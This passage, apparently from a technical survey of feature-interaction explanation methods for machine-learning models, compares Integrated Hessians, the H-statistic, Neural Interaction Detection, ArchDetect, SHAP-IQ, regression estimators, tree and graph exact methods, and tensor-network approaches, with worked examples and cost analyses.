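Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two alternatives. Augmented Integrated Hessians first gives single features and pairs their Möbius coefficients, then applies the original method to whatever remains. Sum of Powers also starts with the Möbius coefficients but divides larger interactions only among groups of the maximum order, favouring groups whose features have higher powers. With a maximum order of 2, the methods give these shares:

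| Term | Integrated Hessians | Augmented version | Sum of Powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁x₂ | pair 1/2, features 1/4 each | pair 1 | pair 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | pairs 2/9 each, features 1/9 each | pairs 2/9 each, features 1/9 each | pairs 1/3 each |
| x₁²x₂x₃ | pairs with x₁ 1/4 each, other pair 1/8, x₁ 1/4, others 1/16 each | same as Integrated Hessians | pairs with x₁ 3/8 each, other pair 1/4 |

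Both alternatives lose the link to Integrated Gradients. For x₁²x₂, Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 of the term to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, and the rows of the original table add up to those shares. The alternatives give the whole term to the pair, and splitting it equally would give each feature 1/2. The original table is therefore better for explaining a feature's Integrated Gradients score, and the augmented version for measuring the size of a pair's interaction.

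### Speed and early applications

Integrated Hessians was attractive mainly for its speed on inputs with many features. In the preprint of *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) timed how long several methods took to compute every pairwise interaction for 1,000 inputs, using five-layer networks with 5, 50 and 500 input features. Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods with few features, but faster than most of them with 500. A sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would have needed about 1,000 hours at 500 features, even with only 200 samples, so they did not run it to completion. The speed of Integrated Hessians came partly from graphics processors, which can compute many second derivatives in parallel.

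The method still needed a lot of time and memory. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) called it "prohibitively slow" even for pairs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its full Hessian has about 23 billion entries and takes up about 90 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

The product of the Hessian and a vector can be computed without storing the full matrix. Each product takes about as long as computing one gradient and needs memory proportional to the number of variables, not its square, according to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which applies this technique to a network's weights. When the variables are input features, one product at each point on the path gives one feature's interactions with all the others. Scoring every pair takes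 one product per feature at each point.

Janizek and colleagues also compared two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence. A convolutional network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. The interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive in DistilBERT, while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad".

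They suggest that such interactions help explain why DistilBERT was more accurate on the whole dataset (91% versus 82%). One sentence is weak evidence for this. The plotted interactions also reach about 0.4 for DistilBERT but only about 0.0015 for the other network, so the negative signs are on very small values.

Integrated Hessians was applied to a network trained on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia patients' cancer cells responded to pairs of drugs. The most important feature was the presence of the drug venetoclax, but its score varied widely between samples. Integrated Hessians traced some of this variation to a negative interaction with a second drug, artemisinin. External data confirmed this interaction (p = 0.0002).

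### Higher-order Integrated Gradients

Janizek and colleagues noted that repeatedly reapplying Integrated Gradients could reach larger groups, but they stopped at pairs. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) worked out the general theory in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. They treat attribution to feature i as an operator Aᵢ that turns one function into another. Applying two operators gives Integrated Hessians, and applying three gives a score AᵢAⱼAₖf for each ordered triple of features. The operators give the same result in any sequence, and summing the scores over one index gives the scores one order lower.

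They tested the theory on 500 noisy samples from

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈,

with all eight features spread evenly between 0 and 1. They fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, and the second- and third-order scores matched the structure of the formula. A second test used a model of house prices in Taipei with six features. Three randomly chosen houses had different single-feature scores but similar patterns of interaction, with distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude acting together. Neither test shows how the method performs on a large network.

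Memory use grows quickly with the order of the interactions. Scores of order L fill a table with L dimensions, so 500 features have 250,000 second-order scores and 125 million third-order scores, although many are duplicates because of symmetry.

The problem with products also gets worse for larger groups. In x₁x₂x₃, each of the 27 third-order scores is 1/27 of the output, but only six of them involve three different features. The method therefore attributes just 22% of the output to the three-way interaction, although the function is a pure three-way interaction. For a product of four features at order 4, the share attributed to the four-way interaction is 9%.

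### H-Sets for images

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives only to find groups of interacting pixels, and scores the groups with a different method. A segmentation model first divides the image into regions. Within a region, the search starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score and computes that pixel's row of the Hessian. It adds the pixels whose second derivative with the starting pixel exceeds a threshold, then repeats from the new pixels until the group reaches a maximum size (2,000 pixels for ordinary photographs). The method produces five groups per image. Computing one row at a time avoids storing the full Hessian.

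The method scores a group by taking random subsets of its pixels, measuring the slope of the output in the direction of each subset along the path from the baseline, and adding up the absolute values. Mehrotra and colleagues describe this as an estimate of the group's Möbius coefficient. But their formula leaves out the alternating signs in that coefficient's definition, so the scores mix main effects with interactions.

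They tested the method on four convolutional networks, using 1,000 correctly classified images. ROAD measures faithfulness by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with estimates based on their neighbours and recording how far the network's output falls. The table gives the results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and higher scores are better. MoXI also scores interactions, between image patches, while DeepLIFT scores single features by comparing a network's internal activity with that at a baseline.

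| Method | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet | MobileNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| MoXI | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| H-Sets | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

H-Sets did better than Integrated Gradients and MoXI on all four networks, but DeepLIFT, which ignores interactions, beat H-Sets on two of them. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from interactions. Starting from random pixels lowered the score on every network, so part of the success comes from Integrated Gradients. On MobileNet, groups of up to 250 pixels scored 0.42 and groups of up to 2,000 scored 0.37, so adding more interacting pixels did not help.

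The search can also miss interactions. Mehrotra and colleagues avoid using the Hessian for scores because it vanishes where the output has levelled off, but the search still relies on it and can fail to find groups there. The threshold also keeps only positive second derivatives, which excludes pixels that duplicate one another.

H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, while Integrated Gradients took at most a quarter of a second. Mehrotra and colleagues have not yet adapted H-Sets to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

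## How can one find which features interact in a trained model?

Forty features form 780 pairs and about a trillion sets, so scoring every set is infeasible for even a moderately long input. Detection finds which sets interact, and attribution then measures what each of those sets contributes to a prediction. A detector can ignore signs and measure only how far a set departs from additivity, but an explanation needs a signed score that makes sense to a reader. For example, "bad" and "awful" have a positive discrete derivative, which correctly shows that the words interact but would be a confusing explanation of a negative review. Tsang and colleagues therefore built ArchDetect to detect interactions and ArchAttribute to score them.

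### Average outputs and the H-statistic

The H-statistic comes from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008). It compares partial dependence functions, which give the model's average output when some features are fixed and the rest vary as they do in the data. Let Fⱼ be this average with feature j fixed, and Fⱼₖ the average with both j and k fixed, each shifted so that its mean over the data is zero. If the two features do not interact, Fⱼₖ equals Fⱼ + Fₖ. The statistic measures the difference:

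H²ⱼₖ = Σ [Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ]² / Σ Fⱼₖ²,

where both sums run over the rows of the dataset. When the features are independent, H² is the variance of the pair's ANOVA part as a share of the variance of Fⱼₖ. A value of 0 means that the average effects of the two features simply add up, and a value of 1 means that the pair has no main effects, only an interaction.

Averaging over the other features can hide an interaction. For example, in three-way XOR with coin flips as inputs, no pair of features appears to interact. Friedman and Popescu also define versions of their statistic that measure interactions among three features and between a single feature and all the others together. Both give the maximum value of 1 for this XOR. They recommend starting with the single-feature version, then looking for the features that interact with any it identifies.

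The denominator causes trouble when two features have little effect. Suppose that four independent features are each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and

f = 10x₁ + 10x₂ + x₁x₂ + 0.01x₃x₄.

| Pair | Variance of the interaction | Variance of Fⱼₖ | H² | Share of the output's variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 201 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| x₃, x₄ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0000005 |

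The second pair gets the highest possible score, although its interaction is a hundred times smaller than the first pair's. *REPID* (2022) proves in general that the denominator depends on the two main effects, so changing a main effect can alter the ranking while the interactions stay the same.

This happens with fitted models too. A common test function is

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise,

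with five more features that have no effect. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, fitted boosted trees to data from this function. The H-statistic missed the interaction between x₁ and x₂ and put two pairs of irrelevant features at the top. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, fitted a random forest instead. The statistic found the true pair this time, but also many strong interactions among the irrelevant features. Most of these disappeared when they left out the denominator.

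Friedman and Popescu anticipated this problem and suggested dividing by the variance of the whole output, as in the last column of the table, when only influential interactions are of interest. They also advised testing only features that are important to the model's predictions.

Greenwell and colleagues propose a different measure. They fix x₂ at each of several values, record how much the average output varies with x₁, and check whether that amount changes. On the test function, this measure ranked the true pair first. However, it misses the interaction in the product x₁x₂ when each feature is either −1 or +1. The output rises with x₁ when x₂ is +1 and falls by the same amount when x₂ is −1, so the amount of variation stays the same and the measure is zero.

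Correlated features can also lead a model to learn an interaction that the real relationship lacks. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal throughout the data, then x₁² and x₁x₂ are nearly equal too, and a model can learn either. For tree-based models, Friedman and Popescu discourage such interactions by favouring repeated splits on the same feature.

The other problem is that partial dependence, and therefore the H-statistic, averages over combinations of features that rarely or never occur, as *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* points out. Inglis and colleagues changed x₅ in the test function so that its correlation with x₄ was about 0.92. The function still only adds these two features, but the random forest showed a moderate interaction between them, even without the H-statistic's denominator. A perfectly additive model would have given zero at any correlation,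 so the forest itself must have departed from additivity, probably where it had little data.

The statistic is also slow to compute. *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives an upper limit of 2n² model runs per pair of features for n rows of data, or two million for 1,000 rows. Using a sample of the rows is faster but makes the results less stable.

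### Reading the weights of a network

In an ordinary feedforward network, interactions arise only where a hidden unit applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, to a sum that depends on several features, because a weighted sum alone cannot create an interaction. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, prove that if a set of features interacts, they must all feed into at least one common hidden unit.

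The reason is that if no unit depends on every member of the set, each unit in the last hidden layer omits at least one member. We can group these units by a member they omit. The output is the sum of the groups, so it is a sum of functions that each omit one member, and by the statistical definition the set does not interact.

The converse usually holds, but units can cancel each other. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ + x₂, in which x₁ and x₂ don't interact.

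Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, looks for these meeting points in the first hidden layer. The strength of a set S at unit i is

ωᵢ(S) = zᵢ × min |Wᵢⱼ|, taken over the features j in S.

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from feature j to unit i, and zᵢ is the unit's influence on the output. To compute zᵢ, one multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adds up the products. For ReLU and other activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1, a change in unit i changes the output by at most zᵢ times as much.

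The formula uses the smallest weight because a feature with a weight of zero cannot interact at that unit, however large the other weights are. Tsang and colleagues also checked this choice on ReLU(ax₁ + bx₂), with both features between −1 and 1. In the best quadratic approximation to this function, the coefficient of x₁x₂ is always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller of |a| and |b|.

The method then builds a ranking greedily. At each unit, it sorts the features by absolute weight and proposes the top two as a set, then the top three, and so on up to all of them. If several units propose the same set, it adds up their strengths. Take an invented network with three features and two first-layer units:

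| Unit | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Weight of x₃ | Influence z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | −2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A yields {x₁, x₂} with strength 2 × 2 = 4 and all three features with strength 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Unit B yields {x₂, x₃} with strength 1 × 1 = 1 and all three features with strength 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Adding the strengths across units ranks {x₁, x₂} first with 4, {x₂, x₃} second with 1 and the triple third with 0.4. A true three-way interaction can still outrank its pairs, because different units may yield different pairs but the same triple. With 30 features and 140 first-layer units, the method considers at most 4,060 candidates out of about a billion possible sets.

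This method requires changes to ordinary training, which leaves almost every weight at least slightly different from zero, so that every unit connects to every feature. Tsang and colleagues add a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unimportant ones towards zero. They also give each feature its own small network and add its output to the total only at the end. Without these separate networks, the main network may model one feature's curved effect using units that also have weights on other features, and the method then reports false interactions.

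The separate networks can also hide a real interaction by approximating it. One of the test functions contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which looks much like a sum of three parabolas. The small networks learned the parabolas, so the interaction largely disappeared from the weights that the method uses.

Weights also only partly show what a network computes. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5) is always on and just adds its inputs, but the method counts it as an interaction. In ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1), the features first meet in the second layer, so the method misses their interaction. It also tends to report a three-way interaction for x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains only pairs.

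The method needs a fully connected first layer, where each weight belongs to one feature and one unit. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so no weight belongs to a single pixel.

### Testing pairs around one input

ArchDetect needs no weights and looks for interactions in a single prediction. The thorough way to test a pair would be to square its discrete derivative in every context and take the average. With 40 features, each pair has about 275 billion contexts. ArchDetect uses only two, one with all the other features masked and one with all of them present:

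strength of i and j = ½ [Δᵢⱼ v(∅)² + Δᵢⱼ v(R)²],

where R contains every feature except i and j. Squaring prevents opposite signs from cancelling. In the majority function of three features, for example, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair zero, but ArchDetect gives it a strength of 1.

Many pairs share the same masked inputs, so p features require p² + p + 2 model runs, or 1,642 for 40 features. With four or five features, the two contexts already cover every possible masked input, so the method needs no fewer runs than testing them all.

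ArchDetect then merges detected pairs that share a feature until no two sets overlap. This recovers the full interacting set because, under the statistical definition, every pair of features in an interacting set also interacts. If a pair did not interact, the model could be written as a sum of two functions, each leaving out one feature of the pair, which would also rule out an interaction among any larger set containing both.

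Suppose a sentiment model gives the review "not very bad, fun" a score of

−x₁ − 2x₃ + 3x₄ + 4x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃,

where x₁ to x₄ stand for "not", "very", "bad" and "fun", and each is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is masked. The full review scores 4. To test "not" and "very" with the other words present, we need four outputs: 4 with both words, 4 with only "not", 0 with only "very" and 1 with neither. The discrete derivative is 4 − 4 − 0 + 1 = 1. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

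| Pair | Derivative, other words masked | Derivative, other words present | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not, very | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| not, bad | 4 | 5 | 20.5 |
| very, bad | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| fun with any other word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the two weaker pairs appears in only one context, so a search that used a single context would have missed one of them. The three detected pairs merge into the group "not very bad", and "fun" stays separate. The group totals are 1 and 3, which add up to the review's score of 4.

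Merging can also create sets that do not interact as a whole. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the first and third features do not interact with each other, but both interact with the second, so merging puts all three in one set. With a longer chain, such as x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₃₉x₄₀, ArchDetect would produce one set of 40 features, and the explanation would be a single score for the entire input. Tsang and colleagues accept merging because sets that don't overlap are easier to display and allow the group totals to add up to the output.

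Using two contexts also requires Tsang and colleagues to assume that no interaction among more than three features depends on some of them being present while others are masked. They argue that this is reasonable for text because a blank token has no meaning to combine with the remaining words.

But a single ReLU unit can break the assumption. Take

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2),

with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. The output is 0 with up to two features present, 1 with three and 2 with all four. For any pair, the derivative is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 when the other two features are masked and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 when both are present. It is 1 only when exactly one of the others is present, which ArchDetect never tests. It therefore reports four separate features, each with a group total of zero, although the output is 2. A model that responds only once a review contains at least three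 words of praise would behave this way.

To test the assumption, Tsang and colleagues added more contexts, chosen at random, for the language model BERT and an image classifier. Adding a third context changed the list of top pairs much less than adding the second had. This suggests that two contexts capture much of what a few random ones would, but the evidence is weak because each new context has less weight in the average than the one before.

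### Deciding where to stop

Interaction strengths in real models are rarely exactly zero, so a detector ranks the interactions and someone has to choose a cutoff. With ArchDetect, the user decides how many pairs to keep. Tsang and colleagues kept three for sentences and five for chest X-rays. The choice matters because one extra pair can merge two large sets of features.

Neural Interaction Detection offers a test based on prediction, which starts with an additive model and adds the top-ranked interactions one by one until the model predicts new data as well as the original network. For California house prices, two interactions were typically enough, and the strongest was between longitude and latitude. For a letter-recognition task, the method returned a single interaction among all 16 features, which is probably accurate but explains little.

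Friedman and Popescu estimate how large the H-statistic would be by chance. They fit an additive model and shuffle its errors among the rows to create artificial outcomes with no interactions. They then train the full model on these outcomes and compute H again. In a simulation with 100 features, they repeated this ten times and subtracted the average from the original H values. The remaining values correctly indicated one three-way interaction and one two-way interaction.

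Diamond, a method from *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), limits the expected share of false discoveries among the interactions it reports. It gives the model an artificial copy of every feature, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations as the original but adds no information about the outcome. Any interaction that involves a knockoff must be false, so Diamond counts how many of these score above a given threshold to estimate how many pairs of original features above it are also false.

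This works only if pairs of real features that don't interact score about the same as pairs that include knockoffs. Chen and colleagues found that existing measures, including Integrated Hessians, failed this condition because their scores include main effects. After the researchers removed those effects, Diamond kept the share of false discoveries below the chosen limit of 20% in simulations with several types of model, including a transformer for tabular data.

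The results still depend on the model. In data on 442 diabetes patients, Diamond found an interaction between body-mass index and blood fats (triglycerides) with three types of model. With the transformer, it instead found interactions between age and sex and between blood pressure and a type of cholesterol. Diamond also cannot distinguish a direct interaction from an indirect one, where two features seem to interact because each interacts with a third. It requires training a new model on the real features and the knockoffs together, so it is better suited to scientific discovery than to examining a model already in use.

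### What replaced reading weights

Neural Interaction Detection has no direct counterpart for language models. A transformer's attention layers compute from the text how much each token uses information from the others, so no fixed weight connects a word to a hidden unit. Newer methods for these models mostly return to masking. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) runs the model on many masked copies of an input, fits boosted trees to the outputs and extracts interactions from the trees. It needs fewer runs than its predecessor, *SPEX* (2025), which uses tens of thousands.

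The saving comes from a pattern observed in language models, where the subsets of a large set with an important interaction usually have important interactions too. This pattern is empirical and can fail, unlike the nesting that ArchDetect relies on, which can be proved. For example, x₁x₂x₃ with a baseline of zeros has a nonzero Möbius coefficient only for the full set. The features that ProxySPEX selected influenced the output over 20% more than those chosen by methods that score features separately. ProxySPEX can also treat a model's attention heads as the features and find heads that interact within a layer or across layers.

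Other researchers have changed the network so that its weights become readable again. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) explains that a typical nonlinear function creates interactions of all orders among its inputs. A bilinear layer avoids this by multiplying two weighted sums. For example,

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂²,

so the interaction between the two inputs has a coefficient of exactly 7, which comes directly from the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, collect these coefficients in a matrix for each output and use its eigenvectors to find the most important patterns. In a small language model, they found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

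The method is exact for one layer, but stacking layers creates higher-order interactions again. It also requires a model with bilinear layers, which perform slightly worse than the nonlinear layers common in language models. The inputs to such a layer are usually internal activations, not words, so another method has to identify what they represent.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures interactions between internal features in networks with ordinary nonlinear layers. The features come from a crosscoder, a separate model that learns to describe a network's activations as combinations of a few recurring features. The measure comes from a mathematical proof about the network's behaviour that treats the features as acting separately. The proof's error term measures how far the features are from acting separately in each nonlinear layer. One proposed use is to flag unusual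 inputs, where features may interact in ways they normally do not.

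## How much do higher-order explanations cost, and what lowers the cost?

The computation needed to explain a prediction with interactions depends on how many scores must be computed and how many masked inputs the model must run on. These two numbers grow at very different rates.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Masked inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
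| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

If each run takes a tenth of a second, running a model on every masked version of a 20-feature input takes about 29 hours. With 30 features it takes more than three years. Marginal masking multiplies these times because it averages the model's output over many rows of data for each masked input.

A low maximum order keeps the number of scores manageable only for short inputs. With 1,000 features, there are 500,500 scores for single features and pairs, and fitting them all by ordinary least squares would need a matrix of about 2 terabytes. Methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX therefore search only for the largest interactions.

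Möbius coefficients need very few runs. A pair's coefficient uses four outputs, and pairs share some of these, so 211 runs give every coefficient up to order 2 for 20 features. Möbius coefficients are also the Shapley-Taylor scores below the maximum order, which Tsai and colleagues call trivial to compute. The other scores need many more runs because they average over contexts.

### Why exact scores are hard to compute

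Computing an exact Shapley value without using the model's structure requires running the model on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. The output for every masked input has a nonzero weight in every Shapley value, so leaving one out could make the score wrong by any amount. The same argument applies to pair scores that average over all contexts.

Knowing how the model works doesn't, in general, make exact computation fast. *SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1994 proof by Deng and Papadimitriou that computing the Shapley value is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites later work for a stronger result, that the problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such problems. Interaction indices that include the Shapley value as their simplest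 case are at least as hard to compute in general. These results concern the worst case over broad families of games and models, so fast exact algorithms may still exist for particular kinds of model.

### Sampling random orderings

The oldest estimators add features to the baseline in random order and average the results over many orderings. For the Shapley interaction index, an ordering can be used to estimate a pair's interaction only if the two features are next to each other, because the index treats the pair as a block.

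An ordering of 20 features has 19 neighbouring pairs, so it updates 19 of the 190 pair scores. This takes 40 model runs: 21 to go from the baseline to the full input, and 19 to add the second member of each neighbouring pair without the first. On average, each pair's score is updated about once every 400 runs. Each ordering updates an even smaller share of the triples, 18 of 1,140.

The Shapley-Taylor index doesn't require the two features in a pair to be next to each other in the ordering, so one ordering updates the estimate for every pair. But most pairs then need extra model outputs. Even if we reuse outputs wherever possible, a single ordering of 20 features takes 211 model runs.

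### Using each run for every score

SHAP-IQ gets more out of each run by rearranging the formula for an index. The usual formula averages discrete derivatives, and each derivative combines several outputs. Fumagalli and colleagues collect the terms that belong to each output instead. The score of a group S becomes

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(s − q) m(t − q) v(T), summed over all sets T,

where s and t are the sizes of S and T, q is the number of members of S that T contains, and m is the weight that the index gives to a derivative in a context of that size. Every output now appears in every score, with a weight that depends only on the sizes and the overlap.

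Take the invented sentiment model for "not very bad, fun" from the previous section. When only "not" and "bad" are present, its output is 1. Under the Shapley interaction index, this one run contributes:

| Pair | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| not, bad | 1/3 |
| very, fun | 1/3 |
| each of the four other pairs | −1/6 |

The six weights add up to zero, so the total of the pair scores stays the same whichever masked inputs of this size we sample. Fumagalli and colleagues prove a general version of this for the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices. As a result, estimates of n-Shapley values and Shapley-Taylor scores still add up exactly to the change in output, however few samples we use. The weights for Faith-Shap do not cancel like this.

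SHAP-IQ runs the model on every masked input that keeps or masks very few features, since there are not many of them. With 20 features, only 422 masked inputs keep or mask at most two. It samples the rest and divides each contribution by the probability of drawing that input, which makes the estimates correct on average. Halving the typical error of the sampled part takes about four times as many samples. The spread of the sampled contributions also gives a margin of error for each score.

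In tests on 14-word film reviews, SHAP-IQ was more accurate than sampling orderings for both indices. It also did better for the Shapley interaction index on photographs divided into 14 regions. The exact part of its estimate did surprisingly well without any sampling.

### Grouping similar masked inputs

SVARM-IQ also uses each run for every score, but reduces the noise by stratification, sorting samples into groups and averaging each group separately. For a given pair, all the masked inputs in a group contain the same members of the pair and the same number of other features. With 20 features, each pair has 4 × 19 = 76 groups. Every masked input belongs to exactly one group per pair, so a single run updates one group average for each of the 190 pairs. The pair's score is a weighted sum of its group averages, with plus and minus signs as in the discrete derivative.

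The method works best when the outputs within a group are similar. In the earlier game with 11 people, a team's output depends only on its size, so the outputs in a group are equal and one sample from each group gives the exact answer. SHAP-IQ's estimates would still vary because its weights change from one sample to the next.

### Estimating scores by regression

The regression that defines Faith-Shap can also be solved on a sample of masked inputs. Tsai and colleagues draw the inputs with probabilities proportional to the Faith-Shap weights and fit the scores to the model's outputs on those inputs.

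If the model has no interactions above the maximum order, the regression fit is exact once there are enough different masked inputs to determine all the scores. For 20 features and their pairs, this can take as few as about 210 model runs. SHAP-IQ would still have sampling error after that many runs. If the model has higher-order interactions, they act as noise in the regression.

In an early test, Tsai and colleagues counted the runs needed to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001, or an error of about 0.03 per score. They explained a BERT model's predictions for 15-word film reviews and a tree-based model's predictions for bank customers described by 17 features.

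| Index | Estimator | Runs, reviews | Runs, bank data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faith-Shap | regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | random orderings | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | random orderings | 3,960 | 10,422 |

The 887 runs are less than 3% of the 32,768 masked inputs of a 15-word review. However, the test compared each index with its own true values. These values can differ in size between the three indices, so the same absolute error may be a larger relative error for one index than for another. The test also used a different kind of estimator for Faith-Shap, with a penalty that pushes small scores towards zero. The results therefore reflect the estimators available at the time as much as the indices, and SHAP-IQ has since improved on random orderings for the other two indices.

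KernelSHAP-IQ, from Fumagalli and colleagues, does the same for the Shapley interaction index, using the least-squares form described earlier. It runs the model on one sample of masked inputs and reuses the outputs at each order, fitting each set of scores to what the lower orders leave unexplained. Their proof covers only pairs, so the method relies on a conjecture for larger groups. The conjecture requires at least twice as many features as the maximum order. If it fails in some case, more model runs would bring the estimates closer to the wrong values.

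For pairs in 14-word reviews, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ were the two best estimators. For triples, KernelSHAP-IQ was better, even though it relies on the conjecture. But errors in KernelSHAP-IQ's lower-order scores carry over to the higher orders. A simpler variant fits all the orders at once and is often accurate with few runs, but its interaction scores do not converge to the true ones.

### Exact scores for trees and graph networks

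Tree-based models permit exact scores because each part of the model uses few features. In a tree of depth 6, each leaf's contribution to the output depends only on the features tested on the way to that leaf. There are at most six of these, and six features have only 64 subsets. The ensemble's output is the sum of the leaves' contributions, so a linear index can be computed for each leaf and added up. An ensemble of 100 such trees has at most 6,400 leaves, and therefore at most 409,600 pairs of a leaf and a subset, regardless of how many columns the dataset has. These trees also cannot contain an interaction among more than six features under baseline or marginal masking.

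For tree models, the *shap* package offers SHAP interaction values, which score only single features and pairs and correspond to n-Shapley values of order 2. TreeSHAP-IQ extends exact computation to larger groups of features. It works directly on the stored trees, so it needs no model runs.

Graph neural networks process data such as molecules, where the features are nodes (atoms) connected by edges (bonds). In each layer, a node receives information from its neighbours, so after three layers its internal representation depends only on the neighbourhood of nodes at most three steps away. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the network then combines the node representations linearly, a group of nodes can have a nonzero Möbius coefficient only if it fits inside one such neighbourhood. The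 paper's algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ, runs the model only for those groups and computes any of the usual indices from the coefficients.

For a molecule with 30 atoms, computing exact scores this way took 7,693 model runs instead of about a billion. The network correctly classified the molecule as mutagenic, and the scores highlighted its NO₂ groups, which chemists know to be responsible. The reduction depends on short distances and sparse connections, which keep neighbourhoods small, because a neighbourhood of just 25 atoms has 33 million subsets. It also depends on the last step being linear. Muschalik and colleagues found that when a deeper network combines the nodes, interactions extend beyond the neighbourhoods.

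### Tensor networks

A tensor network stores a huge table of numbers as a product of many small tables. Two recent methods use this idea, but they save different things.

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) presents TN-SHAP, which saves model runs by fitting a surrogate. The surrogate is a polynomial that, like Owen's, is linear in each feature's participation, and its 2ⁿ coefficients are stored in a tensor network. To score a feature, TN-SHAP sets the participation of all the other features to a fraction t and measures how much adding the feature changes the surrogate's output. This change is a polynomial in t, so n values of t determine it, and its average from t = 0 to t = 1 is the Shapley value. Scoring a pair's interaction takes 4(n − 1) evaluations of the surrogate, or 76 for 20 features.

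The preprint mistakenly prints different weights for the last step. For the function x₁x₂ with an unused third feature, these weights would give x₁ a Shapley value of 1/6 instead of the correct 1/2.

TN-SHAP computes exact scores for its surrogate, and these only approximate the model's scores. If the surrogate's output is within ε of the model's on every masked input, the error is at most 2ε for a Shapley value, 4ε for a pair and 2ᵏε for a group of k features. A surrogate that is always within 0.05 of a predicted probability could give pair scores that are off by as much as 0.2. With many features, there are too many masked inputs to check them all, so in practice ε has to be estimated.

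On artificial functions with 50 features, all of a type that the surrogate can represent exactly, TN-SHAP took 20 milliseconds per input and KernelSHAP-IQ took 447. In the published version, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) report that TN-SHAP was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ on real datasets at similar accuracy. Fitting the surrogate takes additional computation, which they spread over groups of similar inputs.

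TT-FSI has no surrogate error, because it uses the model's outputs on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. It reduces only the arithmetic and memory needed to turn those outputs into Faith-Shap scores. The weights in the Faith-Shap formula depend only on set sizes, so the algorithm can go through the features one at a time and keep track of just two counts.

For 14 features and a maximum order of 3, Kim and Lee's method took 25 milliseconds, while the exact mode of the *shapiq* package took 2 seconds. With 20 features, Kim and Lee's method took 8 seconds, and *shapiq* ran out of memory. Much of the difference comes from *shapiq*'s implementation, which, for n features, built a table with 2ⁿ rows and columns to store only 2ⁿ weights.

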